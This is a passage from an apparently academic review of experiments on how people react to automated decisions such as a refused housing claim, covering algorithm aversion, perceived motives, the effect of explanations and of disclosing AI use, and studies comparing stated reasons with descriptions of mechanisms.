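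The hiring experiments gave mixed results. In one, people rated their outrage at a company before and after learning that it had discriminated. Beforehand, they were more outraged at a company that used an algorithm to screen applicants (24 out of 100) than at one that used a person (11). Learning about the discrimination then raised outrage by 41 points for the algorithm and 49 for the person. The final scores, 64 and 60, didn't differ significantly. So the company got no credit for using a less prejudiced screener, perhaps because people had disliked its use of an algorithm from the start.

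In another experiment, participants compared two companies and blamed the one with the biased algorithm slightly less than the one with the biased specialist (54 against 60). They also praised a company less when its algorithm favoured women than when its specialist did (42 against 51). The biggest difference was in legal liability. The researchers told 225 men that rejected applicants were suing under a law against intentional discrimination. Support for holding the company liable averaged 67 when a person had discriminated and 49 when an algorithm had.

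The liability question was partly about motive, because participants had read that the applicants needed to prove intentional prejudice. Using an algorithm protected the company on that question. An institution that wanted to discriminate could exploit this by choosing a system it knew would produce biased decisions. Bigman and colleagues warn that blaming the algorithm may protect a company's reputation while making discrimination seem more acceptable. Most mechanistic explanations omit what onlookers would need to know to recognize that the discrimination was intended: who chose the system, what that person knew about its errors, and whether the institution passed over a fairer alternative.

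### Other reasons to dislike an algorithm

Much of the research on algorithm aversion concerns performance rather than motives. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a human's forecasts and a statistical model's, for example of how well students would do. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human. People seem to forgive a person's errors more easily than a model's, perhaps because they expect a person to learn from them.

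In a 2018 follow-up, Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This gave people more control without changing the motives behind the forecasts, if forecasts can be said to have motives. The housing claimant has no such control, but a right to correct his income record might have some of the same effect.

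In several experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite of aversion, which they called algorithm appreciation. People relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from other people. The participants generally hadn't just watched the algorithm fail, which may account for much of the difference from the 2015 results. In both lines of research, people were choosing a tool for making estimates, so they had little reason to wonder whose interests it served.

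Reactions also depend on the task. Min Kyung Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, asked 228 Americans about decisions that managers make. Some needed mechanical skills, such as processing numbers, and others needed human skills, such as subjective judgement. People rated algorithms and managers about the same at the mechanical tasks. At the human tasks, they thought algorithms were less fair and less trustworthy than managers, because algorithms lacked intuition. Lee had expected people to think algorithms were fairer at these tasks, since an algorithm has no favourites.

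The machine's freedom from favouritism didn't make up for its apparent lack of ability, which is a problem for the view that only motives matter. Participants also found it dehumanising for a machine to evaluate people, whereas a manager's evaluation offered the possibility of recognition. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) similarly found that people considered personnel decisions less fair when algorithms made them, because they thought algorithms reduced employees to numbers and ignored whatever was hard to measure.

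People who feel that a machine has reduced them to a number may still be judging the institution's motives indirectly, as Lind and Tyler's relational account would suggest. A claimant may conclude that an agency doesn't care about him if it won't assign a person to read his file. Or he may think that a machine will miss something important. These experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations, which would require different remedies.

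In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) showed participants assessments of whether people would repay loans, some of which were biased against women. Participants read that either an analyst or a statistical model had made the assessments. Although the assessments were identical, participants rated the model as less accurate, less fair and harder to interpret than the analyst. They judged the biased analyst about as favourably as the unbiased model.

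This can be consistent with the finding that biased algorithms cause less outrage, because a person can think that a machine is unfit to judge loans without being angry at it. When the hiring researchers asked about fairness after revealing the discrimination, the algorithm scored 18 out of 100 and the human 20, which was not a significant difference. They suggest that the discrimination had outweighed any general dislike of algorithmic hiring. Measuring only fairness or only outrage could therefore give a misleading picture of how people respond to an automated refusal.

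### When having no motives is an advantage

People who distrust an official's motives may prefer a machine because it has none. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) describes an experiment in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that the local force had too few Black officers. In another study it cites, students thought an algorithm would decide university admissions more fairly and with less bias than a human committee. Similarly, *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* (Bigman, Yam and colleagues) found that people favour algorithms more when inequality is a threat.

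However, most people don't want to remove humans altogether. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked 1,598 Americans about policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees. Participants thought the fairest procedure was for an official to consult an algorithm but always analyse the case personally, and the least fair was full automation. An official working alone scored about the same as one who usually just followed the algorithm. Beliefs about accuracy explained part of the pattern. Officials deciding alone scored lower in policing than in the other two areas, possibly because people are more suspicious of police motives, but the study didn't test that.

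Nearly all of these experiments were done before chatbots became common, and the machines in them are mostly scoring systems that never speak to anyone. A system that can hold a conversation may seem more like a person with aims of its own. In one of the hiring experiments, when Bigman and colleagues described an algorithm as humanlike, with tastes and opinions, people thought it was more prejudiced (60 against 46 out of 100) but were no more outraged (52 in both versions). The researchers suggest that people also trust and forgive a humanlike machine more, which cancelled out the effect of the suspected motive. If so, a chatbot that refused the housing claimant might seem more prejudiced than a scoring formula without making him any angrier.

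### The illusion of understanding people

Participants in the loan experiment found the analyst easier to interpret than the model, although the assessments were identical. People may overestimate how well they understand human decisions. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) found that people felt they understood a doctor's diagnosis better than an algorithm's, but their sense of understanding the doctor was partly an illusion, and it weakened when they tried to explain how a doctor reaches a decision. Because they felt they understood algorithms less, they were less willing to use them.

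Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) attribute the illusion to projection. People imagine how they would have made someone else's decision and mistake this for knowledge of that person's mind. They do this less with algorithms. A claimant who pictures a caseworker becoming suspicious after comparing two income figures may feel that he understands why his claim was refused, even if the real reason was a quota or the caseworker's bad mood.

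The illusion helps explain why people ask for mechanistic explanations of algorithms but seldom of officials. They think they already understand how officials decide. It also weakens the argument that people's acceptance of unexplained decisions from judges and doctors shows they don't care about mechanisms. They may care but wrongly believe they understand how those decisions are made. If so, explaining an algorithm could raise acceptance by giving people the same feeling of understanding they have about humans, whether or not they learn anything useful.

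The experiments can be sorted by what seems to drive the reaction and by who is reacting.

| Finding | Main cause | Who was reacting |
|---|---|---|
| Less punishment when dice chose (Falk and colleagues) | Intention | People who had lost or gained money |
| Less outrage at a biased algorithm (Bigman and colleagues) | Motive | Onlookers |
| More outrage if its programmers seemed sexist (Bigman and colleagues) | Motive | Onlookers |
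| Avoiding a model after seeing it err (Dietvorst and colleagues) | Performance | Users choosing a tool |
| Using a model more if they could adjust it (Dietvorst and colleagues) | Control | Users choosing a tool |
| Thinking algorithms unfair at human tasks (Lee) | Ability and recognition | Readers of a workplace scenario |
| Reluctance to use medical algorithms (Cadario and colleagues) | Feeling of understanding | Potential patients |

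The evidence that people care about motives is clearest among those who had suffered a loss or were watching someone else suffer one, while the evidence that they care about performance and control is clearest among those choosing a tool for their own use. A refused claimant is more like the first group, which suggests that he would care more about motives than the literature on algorithm aversion implies. But participants in the hiring experiments were judging discrimination against somebody else, and the researchers note that people who are discriminated against might react differently.

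## How far does explaining how a system works raise acceptance?

People who receive an explanation of an automated decision usually trust the system somewhat more than people who don't. The effect is small on average, and several good experiments have found none. Part of the effect seems to come from what people conclude about an institution that chooses to explain itself, so some of the evidence for mechanistic explanation may be evidence about perceived motives.

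### A refused visa and a suspicion of fraud

The best evidence for mechanistic explanation comes from public administration, where researchers have tested it on decisions much like the housing claimant's. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports experiments with two scenarios: a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. The experiments compared accessibility (outsiders can inspect the algorithm) with explainability (people get an understandable account of the decision). Explainability did more for trust, and some of the benefit extended to the human decision-maker, so a list of factors might improve the claimant's opinion of the agency as well as of its scoring system. But the effects were not robust across the two decisions.

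Access understandably did less, since few visa applicants could make sense of a government's code. In BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), a study published by the UK government, members of the public became more interested in public-sector algorithms after seeing some examples, but still thought they would be unlikely to use information about them in daily life. Access could reassure such people only if they expected journalists or auditors to examine the code on their behalf.

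Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*, repeated the study in China. Explanations again raised trust, but accessibility mattered too, and transparency had larger effects where officials had more discretion. FORRT's page on *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, part of an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed. The finding about discretion may suggest why explanations work. Officials with more discretion have more opportunity to act on bad motives, so an explanation can relieve more suspicion. Neither experiment tested this, and both measured trust rather than willingness to accept the decision.

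Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring behaviour in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*. They built a mock version of a tool that the Dutch police use to assess reports of online trade fraud, such as fake web shops. In a representative survey experiment with 717 people, every type of explanation they tried raised trust and made people more likely to follow the tool's recommendation. A second experiment, with 1,005 people, tested specific instructions for getting the result a person wanted. They concluded that explanations in any form strengthen trust and behaviour based on trust.

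The effect also appears outside government. *Explaining Algorithms* (Boulu-Reshef and Louafi, 2026) surveyed nationally representative samples in France, Germany and Italy about six systems, in areas ranging from health and employment to online shopping. Adding a non-technical explanation to a neutral description made people modestly more willing to delegate decisions to a system, but their concerns persisted, especially about privacy.

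More information may also help people feel that an institution has treated them properly. Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, varied how much people were told about an automated loan decision: the relevant factors, their importance, and what would have changed the result. The amount of information affected whether people thought the explanation was adequate, and those who thought so also rated the system as more trustworthy. The first finding shows little more than that participants noticed the extra information. The second is a correlation, with the same weakness as the link between perceived fairness and acceptance in the police surveys.

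Their participants' comments are more useful to someone drafting a refusal letter. People wanted explanations that were consistent, showed which way each factor pushed the decision, and suggested something they could do about it. The housing claimant's list of factors meets the second request but only part of the third, because he can correct a mistake in his tax record but can't undo two changes of address.

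### The average effect

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined the results of 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. The pooled correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), where 0 would mean they were unrelated and 1 would mean trust rose in perfect step with explainability. Squaring 0.196 gives about 0.04, so explainability accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust.

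In an experiment that gave half of its participants an explanation, this correlation would mean a difference in trust of about 0.4 standard deviations between the two halves. By comparison, outrage in the large British sample was 0.26 standard deviations lower when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. Trust and outrage are different, so this comparison is only a rough guide to size, but it suggests that the effect of explanations is not trivial next to that of perceived motives.

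Atf and Lewis estimated that 78 per cent of the variation in results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Their figures imply that the true correlation varies between settings with a standard deviation of about 0.095, so in a new setting it could plausibly be anywhere between 0.01 and 0.38. An agency that adds explanations to its refusal letters might see a worthwhile gain in trust or none at all, and it couldn't predict which from the average.

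Even the average should be treated with caution. Atf and Lewis selected studies that reported statistics typical of questionnaires, in which the same people often rate both how well they understand a system and how much they trust it. Someone who likes a system for other reasons may rate both highly. Atf and Lewis also say they excluded qualitative studies without statistics, but they count 30 of the 90 studies as relying on interviews and observation. They define trust as confidence in a system's performance, which leaves out the more personal kind of trust. A positive correlation is therefore weak evidence that explanations convince people an institution is honest.

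The average also depends on what the explanations revealed. Atf and Lewis cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her co-authors, who point out that an interpretable model can just as easily create distrust, because it lets people see whether they should trust it. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which some people thought an algorithm was less fair once they understood it, because the definition of fairness it used differed from their own. If researchers mostly explain reasonable systems to their participants, their results will overstate how much explanation would help an agency with a harsh system.

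### Too much detail

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) describes a university class in which some teaching assistants marked homework more harshly than others. Students were upset until the instructor promised to adjust the grades statistically. They became upset again when the instructor showed them the original and adjusted grades.

Kizilcec tested this with 103 learners on an online course, who graded one another's essays. Some saw only their final grade. Others also read that an algorithm had adjusted the grade for their peers' bias and accuracy. A third group saw their final grade, this explanation, their peers' original grades and how the algorithm had changed them. Kizilcec counted learners as disappointed if they had given themselves over 2 points more than they received. The table shows their average trust in the grading system, on a scale from 0 to 6.

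| What learners saw | Disappointed learners | Other learners |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and peers' original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

With a short explanation, disappointed learners trusted the system as much as the others. With the extra detail, they again trusted it less. Kizilcec suggests the detail either confused people or drew their attention back to the grade they disliked. Learners did report understanding the system less well when they saw more about it.

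The amount of detail made no significant difference on average across all the learners. Such averaging may be why studies of explanation disagree so often, since many don't separate people who got bad news from people who got what they expected. The groups in this study were small. Kizilcec tested the gap between disappointed and other learners, but reports no separate test of the rise from 3.02 to 3.72.

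The explanation that worked also did more than describe a mechanism. It mentioned an "expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which can't have meant much to most learners, but it also said that the method corrected for harsh graders. Kizilcec thinks this claim to fairness may have been necessary. Learners may have come away knowing little more about how the grading worked but surer that somebody had tried to make it fair.

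*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek et al., 2018) tested several styles of explanation in scenarios about loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. Every scenario ended badly for the person concerned. One style listed how much each factor had counted, for example, and another described the most similar case in the system's training data. The style mattered mainly to people who saw several and could compare them. When people saw the same style each time, differences between the scenarios outweighed any effect of the explanation. A claimant usually gets one letter and has nothing to compare it with, so an agency's choice of style may not affect his reaction much.

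Participants in these studies also worried about dignity, and about decisions that generalise from other people. A clear explanation can strengthen these objections, for example when a claimant learns that the system reduced him to a score of 78.

Binns and colleagues chose not to examine how faithfully an explanation reflects the model's logic. Their results, like most in this field, describe how people react to an explanation, and would be the same if the explanation were false.

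### When people already have an opinion

Explanations have raised acceptance least among people who use a system as an adviser. In *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026) ran a randomised trial with clients of a French robo-adviser, a service that recommends investments automatically. Some clients saw graphs showing what had determined their recommended level of risk, while others saw the usual screen. The graphs did not make clients more likely to accept the recommendation or to engage with the platform.

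Two of the same researchers found a modest benefit from explanations in the three-country survey, where nothing was at stake. The different results could mean that people overestimate how much explanations affect them, as people in the Swedish experiments seemed to overestimate how much they would mind losing. But the robo-adviser's clients had already chosen the service, so they may have had little distrust for an explanation to remove.

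Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, found that police officers trusted and followed an AI system's recommendations when these matched their own intuition. Explanations had no effect on their trust. Relying on intuition may lead officers to reject faulty recommendations, but it also limits how far a fair system could correct a biased officer.

In one workplace, a model that staff could understand was less persuasive than one they couldn't. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-Making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of employees at a large fashion company who decided how many products to send to each shop. Some decisions came with recommendations from an interpretable model and others from an uninterpretable model that performed about as well. When employees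 felt very uncertain, they followed the uninterpretable model more, and made better decisions as a result.

Interviews suggested two reasons. Employees who could see how the interpretable model worked made up stories about what it had missed, then overruled it to correct the supposed mistake. They couldn't see how the other model worked, but they trusted it because they knew that colleagues had helped to develop and test it. The interviews took place afterwards, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

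General knowledge of statistics does not reliably make people more trusting of algorithms either. Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, studied 1,921 people from 20 countries. Those with better statistical literacy trusted algorithms less when the stakes were high, but more when the stakes were low and the algorithm was familiar. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that educating the public may not make people accept automated benefit decisions.

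In Kizilcec's experiment, explanation helped people who had just received bad news. The housing claimant is in that position, unlike an investor or a police officer, so explanation could still help him despite the failures among users. But those failures count against the idea that understanding a system generally leads people to accept its decisions.

### Empty explanations

Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues found that every type of explanation helped. They suggest that people may trust the police tool more because they see the government making an effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. If people responded mainly to what they learned, better explanations should work much better than poor ones.

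The classic evidence that an explanation's content may not matter comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which someone asked to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. When the person wanted to copy only five pages, 60 per cent agreed to a request with no reason. Agreement rose to 94 per cent when the person gave a real reason (being in a rush), and to 93 per cent when they added only "because I have to make copies", which gives no reason.

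When the favour was larger, at 20 pages, about 24 per cent agreed with or without the empty reason, compared with 42 per cent for the real reason. People seem to examine a reason more carefully when they have something to lose by agreeing. Losing housing support is far worse than waiting for someone to copy 20 pages, so an agency shouldn't expect an empty explanation to satisfy many claimants.

Eiband and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the same idea with a system that recommended food. Participants got a real explanation, an empty one or none, and the real and empty explanations produced similar levels of trust. But the study had only 30 participants, about ten per group, so even a fairly large difference between real and empty explanations could easily have gone unnoticed. The stakes were also closer to those of the five-page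 request than to those of a refused benefit.

Even if empty explanations reliably raised acceptance, the effect could have several causes. Langer and her co-authors thought people responded out of habit to the familiar form of a request with a reason. An empty explanation might also make people feel they understand a decision when they don't, as happens with doctors' decisions. The third possibility, and the only one that involves motives, is that people take the explanation as a sign of good will, because an institution that didn't care about them wouldn't have bothered to give one.

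There is some direct evidence that explanations change beliefs about motives. Wang and Benbasat (2007), in *Recommendation agents for electronic commerce*, studied explanations from an online shopping adviser. Consumers who used explanations of how the adviser worked came to believe more strongly in both its competence and its benevolence. "Why" explanations also raised beliefs in its benevolence, and explanations of trade-offs raised beliefs in its integrity. So a purely mechanistic explanation can alter perceived motives, at least when people choose to read it.

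Explaining how a system works could raise acceptance through the explanation's content, as Lee and See expected, as well as through the effort it shows. A shopper who sees that an adviser ranks cameras by the features she asked for learns that it doesn't rank them by the shop's profit margin. In that case the mechanism is evidence about the motive, which an explanation without content couldn't provide.

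Sometimes explaining how a system works adds little once people know who made it. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna where residents helped design a digital tool that showed them their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of how the tool calculated the figures, but the account had no notable effect on their experience or their intention to use the tool. They trusted the tool largely because they believed that researchers, rather than a company seeking profit, had made it. This was a case study, and the residents might have thought well of the researchers because they had worked with them.

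### Separating good will from understanding

If explanations raise acceptance partly because people take them as signs of good will, some of the effect that researchers credit to mechanistic explanation comes from how people perceive the institution's motives. Existing experiments can't show how much, because the institution in each one gives people information and appears to make an effort at the same time.

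An experiment could separate the two using the same approach as the dice game in Zurich, where people reacted much less to a move that nobody had chosen. All participants would read about the same refusal of housing support and receive an explanation. Half would get the real list of factors, and half would get an uninformative explanation of the same length, saying that the system had processed their details and compared their score with the threshold. Half of each group would read that the agency had decided to explain its refusals. The others would read that an outside regulator had drawn lots to decide which claimants got an explanation, so that receiving one would reveal nothing about the agency's attitude. The table shows how much acceptance each account predicts.

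| Explanation | If understanding matters | If a sign of good will matters |
|---|---|---|
| Real, agency's choice | High | High |
| Real, by lot | High | Low |
| Empty, agency's choice | Low | High |
| Empty, by lot | Low | Low |

If both matter, the first group would accept the refusal most readily and the last group least. With about 800 participants, the experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations from either source. Researchers would also need to ask participants what they believed about the agency's motives, to check that the story about the regulator had affected those beliefs.

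The design has a gap, because participants may infer something about motives from the content of a real list of factors, even when the regulator's lottery produced it. To close the gap, the researchers could first show some participants good evidence of the agency's motives, such as its fixed-fee contract and its audit. If the list mattered less to these participants than to the rest, as the chance to speak did in the 1998 experiment on the fairness shortcut, the rest had probably been using the list to judge the agency's motives.

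The positive results are ambiguous until somebody runs such an experiment. In Boulu-Reshef and Louafi's survey, explanations raised willingness to delegate mainly by improving people's general attitudes to the systems, and less by changing their beliefs. People may have warmed to the systems without learning much about them, but this kind of statistical breakdown can't show what caused the warmer attitudes.

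### Admitting to the use of AI

An institution has to disclose that it uses a system before it can explain how the system works, and that disclosure can itself lower trust. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, reported 13 experiments in which people trusted supervisors, professors, analysts, investment funds and others less if they disclosed that they had used AI than if they didn't. Trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so any trust gained by volunteering the information did not offset the trust lost by disclosing AI use.

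In a later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann (2026) asked why. They had 94 Americans imagine working at a warehouse and read a letter from the managing director dismissing a colleague. Half of them also saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT. This group trusted the director less, averaging 2.38 compared with 2.81 among those who saw no mention of AI, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. They also thought the director was less typical, less committed to the job and less authentic.

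These are partly judgements about motives. In a companion study, 76 of 130 people had concerns about a manager who used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Asked how this might affect whether the manager was doing the job properly, participants mostly talked about effort and duty. One said that such managers "could be seen as taking the easy route". An explanation suggests that the institution has taken trouble over people, and disclosing the use of AI seems to have the opposite effect.

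The 2026 experiment shows that disclosure lowered trust, but it is weaker evidence for why, because the researchers measured beliefs about commitment and authenticity without varying them. It also used an extreme case, a dismissal letter, which most people would expect a manager to write personally, whereas few expect a benefits agency to work out every score by hand. Schilke and Reimann think the loss of trust may shrink as AI becomes a normal part of work, since people will have less reason to question it.

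Explaining how a system works may restore some of the trust lost by disclosing its use, although none of these experiments tested the two together. An agency that conceals its scoring system avoids a modest loss of trust but risks a larger one if a third party exposes it. In the 2025 experiments, trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when people disclosed it themselves.

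## What happens when reasons and mechanisms are tested in the same experiment?

Most experiments on acceptance vary either what people know about a system or what they believe about the institution behind it. Comparing results between the two kinds of experiment is risky because the participants, decisions and questions all differ. A few studies have varied both at once, and their results conflict. German students thought an automated job interview was fairer when they read why it was useful than when they read what it analysed. People in Singapore gave AI companies slightly more credit for explaining their technology than for thinking about society and listening to customers. Much of the conflict comes from what the researchers chose to compare, and none of the studies gave people evidence they could use to judge an institution's motives.

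### An interview with a virtual character

Langer, Baum and colleagues (2021), in *Spare me the details*, asked 124 German students to imagine that a company liked their job application and had invited them to an online interview with a virtual character. The researchers divided the students at random into four groups of 31:

- One group read nothing more.
- One read what the program analysed. It could recognise eye movements, smiles, nods and crossed arms, and it measured the pitch, volume and pauses of a person's speech.
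- One read why this was useful. The program could infer personality traits, which helped to judge whether an applicant suited the job. It also tried to calm applicants, and studies suggested that people preferred a virtual character in this kind of interview.
- One read both what the program analysed and why.

Everyone then watched the same video, in which the virtual interviewer noticed that an applicant was nervous and reassured her. The video ended before any decision, so the students were reacting to the procedure and not to a rejection.

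| What students read | Fairness (1–5) | Creepiness (1–7) | Privacy concerns (1–7) | Appeal of the employer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 2.72 | 3.37 | 4.38 | 2.95 |
| What the program analyses | 2.31 | 4.08 | 5.07 | 2.63 |
| Why it is useful | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4.49 | 3.06 |
| Both | 2.81 | 3.83 | 4.85 | 2.99 |

On average, reading the reasons raised perceived fairness by 0.39 points. Reading about the mechanism lowered it by 0.30 points, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. Reading about the mechanism also clearly made the interview seem creepier, by 0.77 points, and raised privacy concerns. Adding the reasons did little to reduce the creepiness.

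The 0.69-point gap in fairness ratings between students who read only reasons and those who read only about the mechanism is fairly secure. The published averages and spreads imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.26 to 1.12. The evidence that giving reasons is better than giving no further information is much weaker. Students who read only reasons rated the interview 0.28 points fairer than students who read nothing more, with an interval from about −0.19 to 0.75. The three informed groups averaged 2.71, almost exactly the same as the uninformed group's average. With only 31 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.7 standard deviations between any two groups, so reasons could have a moderate benefit or none.

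Langer and colleagues suggest that people who hear nothing about a tool may assume it works because the company uses it. A list of the facial movements it tracks then gives them something new to worry about. Reasons may help by keeping people from thinking that the company should have done things differently.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing reasons and mechanisms directly, but the reasons were only a stated rationale. That rationale omitted the most obvious motive for automating interviews, which is saving interviewers' time. It also included the claim that the program was good at its job, so it may have worked by making the program seem competent rather than making the company seem well-meaning.

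The mechanism in the experiment was also unusually intrusive. A description of a program that watches your face could easily cause more alarm than a list of the factors in a benefit decision. But Langer and colleagues cite an earlier study by LaHuis and others that used an ordinary test of cognitive ability. Applicants in that study found a short statement that the test was relevant to the job fairer than a detailed account of how researchers had established this. So detail may make a procedure seem less fair even when the procedure isn't intrusive. However, a 2009 meta-analysis by Truxillo and colleagues found that information generally improved applicants' reactions to hiring procedures, most of them conventional.

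If the results hold for real applicants, a company that wants to attract them has an incentive to say little about how its interviews work. Langer and colleagues recognise this and conclude that lawmakers may have to require disclosures that companies would rather avoid. Illinois has had such a law for video interviews since 2020. That applicants are happier without certain information is a poor reason to withhold it, especially if knowing it would make them object.

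### Companies that explain and companies that listen

Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, got a different ranking when they asked 600 people in Singapore to rate imaginary AI companies. Each company had a five-statement description, with one statement per feature, and each feature had three levels. Everyone rated 40 companies. The first 13 were practice, and the researchers analysed the other 27, a total of 16,200 ratings. The table shows how much each level added to a company's rating compared with the lowest level of the same feature.

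| Feature | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations of how its AI works | None | Selective: +0.87 | Full: +1.82 |
| Benevolence | Neither envisions benefits for society nor uses customers' feedback | Envisions benefits: +0.69 | Envisions benefits and uses feedback: +1.52 |
| Standards | Its own | National: +0.47 | International: +0.62 |
| Training data | A little, from public sources | A lot, from public sources: +0.43 | A little, designed for the task: +0.02 |
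| Reliability | Works in standard environments | And in certain complex ones: +0.12 | And in a variety of complex ones: +0.14 |

Prissé and colleagues do not state the end points of the rating scale, so the gains are more informative when compared with one another. Their model predicts a rating of about 2.9 for a company at the lowest level of every factor and 7.0 for one at the highest. Full explanations account for 44 per cent of that difference, benevolence for 37 per cent, international standards for 15 per cent and reliability for 3 per cent.

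Explanation therefore matters most, but only if the company explains everything. A company that gave selective explanations gained 0.87 points, far less than the 1.52 for the highest level of benevolence. Selective explanation is probably more realistic, because real companies keep some of their technology secret. Prissé and colleagues thought companies were unlikely to disclose everything voluntarily, because competitors could copy them. Going from selective to full explanations added 0.94 points, only slightly more than the 0.84 from starting to use customers' feedback.

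The feature the researchers called benevolence is also an odd mixture of envisioning a technology's benefits for society and listening to customers. A company can do the first without caring about those benefits, and the second because it helps sell more. The statements did not cover who owned the company, how it made money or what it had done when profit and safety conflicted. The researchers considered including ethical behaviour, which is closer to motive, but left it out because they regarded it as a prerequisite for any company.

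The explanations were equally hypothetical. Participants read that a company "provides full explanations on how its AI technology work" but never saw an explanation. The researchers expected laypeople to care less about understanding the technology themselves than about whether some authority in society understood it and approved. They concluded that participants mainly wanted evidence of the company's good will. If so, the 1.82 points measure how people feel about a company that is willing to open itself to scrutiny, which is partly a judgement about its motives. Reading an actual explanation might have a quite different effect, as it did on the German students.

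Explanation and benevolence also reinforced each other. When the researchers allowed for combinations of features, full explanations added 1.77 points to a company's rating at the lowest level of benevolence and 2.17 at the highest. Prissé and colleagues think people believe a company's stated intentions when its actions support them.

In Singapore, an explanation mattered more when people had been told that the company's motives were good. If people valued explanations mainly as a clue to motives, it should have mattered less. The result is closer to that of the Swedish experiments, in which a chance to speak raised acceptance only if the manager had a reputation for being unbiased. People may doubt that an uncaring company's explanations are honest or complete. However, participants learned of the company's benevolence only from a vague sentence, so they may still have had plenty of uncertainty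 about its motives that an explanation could reduce.

In a second task, participants chose between two companies, each average in every respect but one. When that one feature was good, 57.5 per cent preferred a company with full explanations to one with the highest benevolence. When it was bad, 62 per cent preferred a company with the lowest benevolence to one that explained nothing. In both cases, most participants put explanation ahead of benevolence. But they were evenly split between a company that explained nothing and one that followed only its own internal standards, although an average level of explanation had counted for nearly twice as much as national standards in the ratings. So even within one study, the importance of a feature depended on how the researchers asked about it.

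### Reasons and procedures when officials decide

Political scientists have made a similar comparison for decisions by people, between transparency about the reasons for a decision and transparency about the process that led to it, such as hearings and negotiations. This process is only roughly comparable to how an algorithm works, since it includes who took part and whether anyone listened to them.

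In a 2014 experiment by Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues, participants read about a school adopting new rules of conduct. Those who read the reasons for the rules accepted the decision more readily, while those who read about the deliberations did not. The result clearly favors giving reasons, though again the experiment tested only stated reasons.

In *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues (2019) expected the same result when they tested 1,546 Dutch adults. Each participant read about a regulator of financial markets, education or health care. One group got only a general description. The others read that the regulator had caught an organisation breaking the rules, given it a second chance and then imposed a heavy penalty. Some of them also read about the procedure, including hearings, some read that the regulator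 wanted to protect vulnerable customers, patients or pupils, and some read both.

People who learned about the decision trusted the regulator more than people who got only the general description. Also learning about the process or the reasons made no difference overall. Even the initial gain may have had little to do with transparency. Everyone who learned about the decision also learned that the regulator had punished an offender, so they may have given it credit for doing its job. Participants generally approved of the penalty more than of the second chance.

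Reasons did better than the other kinds of information for the education inspectorate. Participants considered its decision the hardest of the three, perhaps because a fine would take money from a school and hurt its pupils. Reasons may have helped more here because people have more use for them when they aren't sure a decision is right. But reasons did better in only one of three tests, and the group that got reasons alone was compared with a mixed group that included people who got both reasons and process. This possible exception is worth testing on refused benefit claims, which can also seem harsh.

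The stated reason, protecting vulnerable people, was the closest thing to a motive in the experiment. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues asked separately about the regulator's competence, benevolence and integrity, but combined the answers into one score because they were so similar. The experiment therefore can't show whether the reason made the regulator seem more benevolent.

### When the mechanism is the bad news

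These studies mostly described systems and institutions that were behaving reasonably. *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) also described some that were not. In its nine surveys, over 4,200 Americans read short descriptions of companies' decisions about online advertisements, music recommendations, video removals, hiring and insurance claims, and rated how much they agreed that each decision was legitimate, from −100 to +100.

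The descriptions varied in whether the outcome was good for the person, what information the decision was partly based on, and what checks the company had. The table comes from two of the surveys. One varied everything, and the other left out the information behind the decision.

| Feature, and what it is compared with | Everything varied | Information left out |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outcome (good outcome) | −16.7 | −27.4 |
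| Decision used race (online activity) | −39.6 | – |
| Decision used the day of the week (online activity) | −22.9 | – |
| Right of appeal (notice that a computer decided) | +1.7 | +8.3 |
| Yearly independent audit (notice) | +2.2 | +3.0 |
| Professional overseeing the system (notice) | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Impact assessment (notice) | −2.0 | −4.6 |

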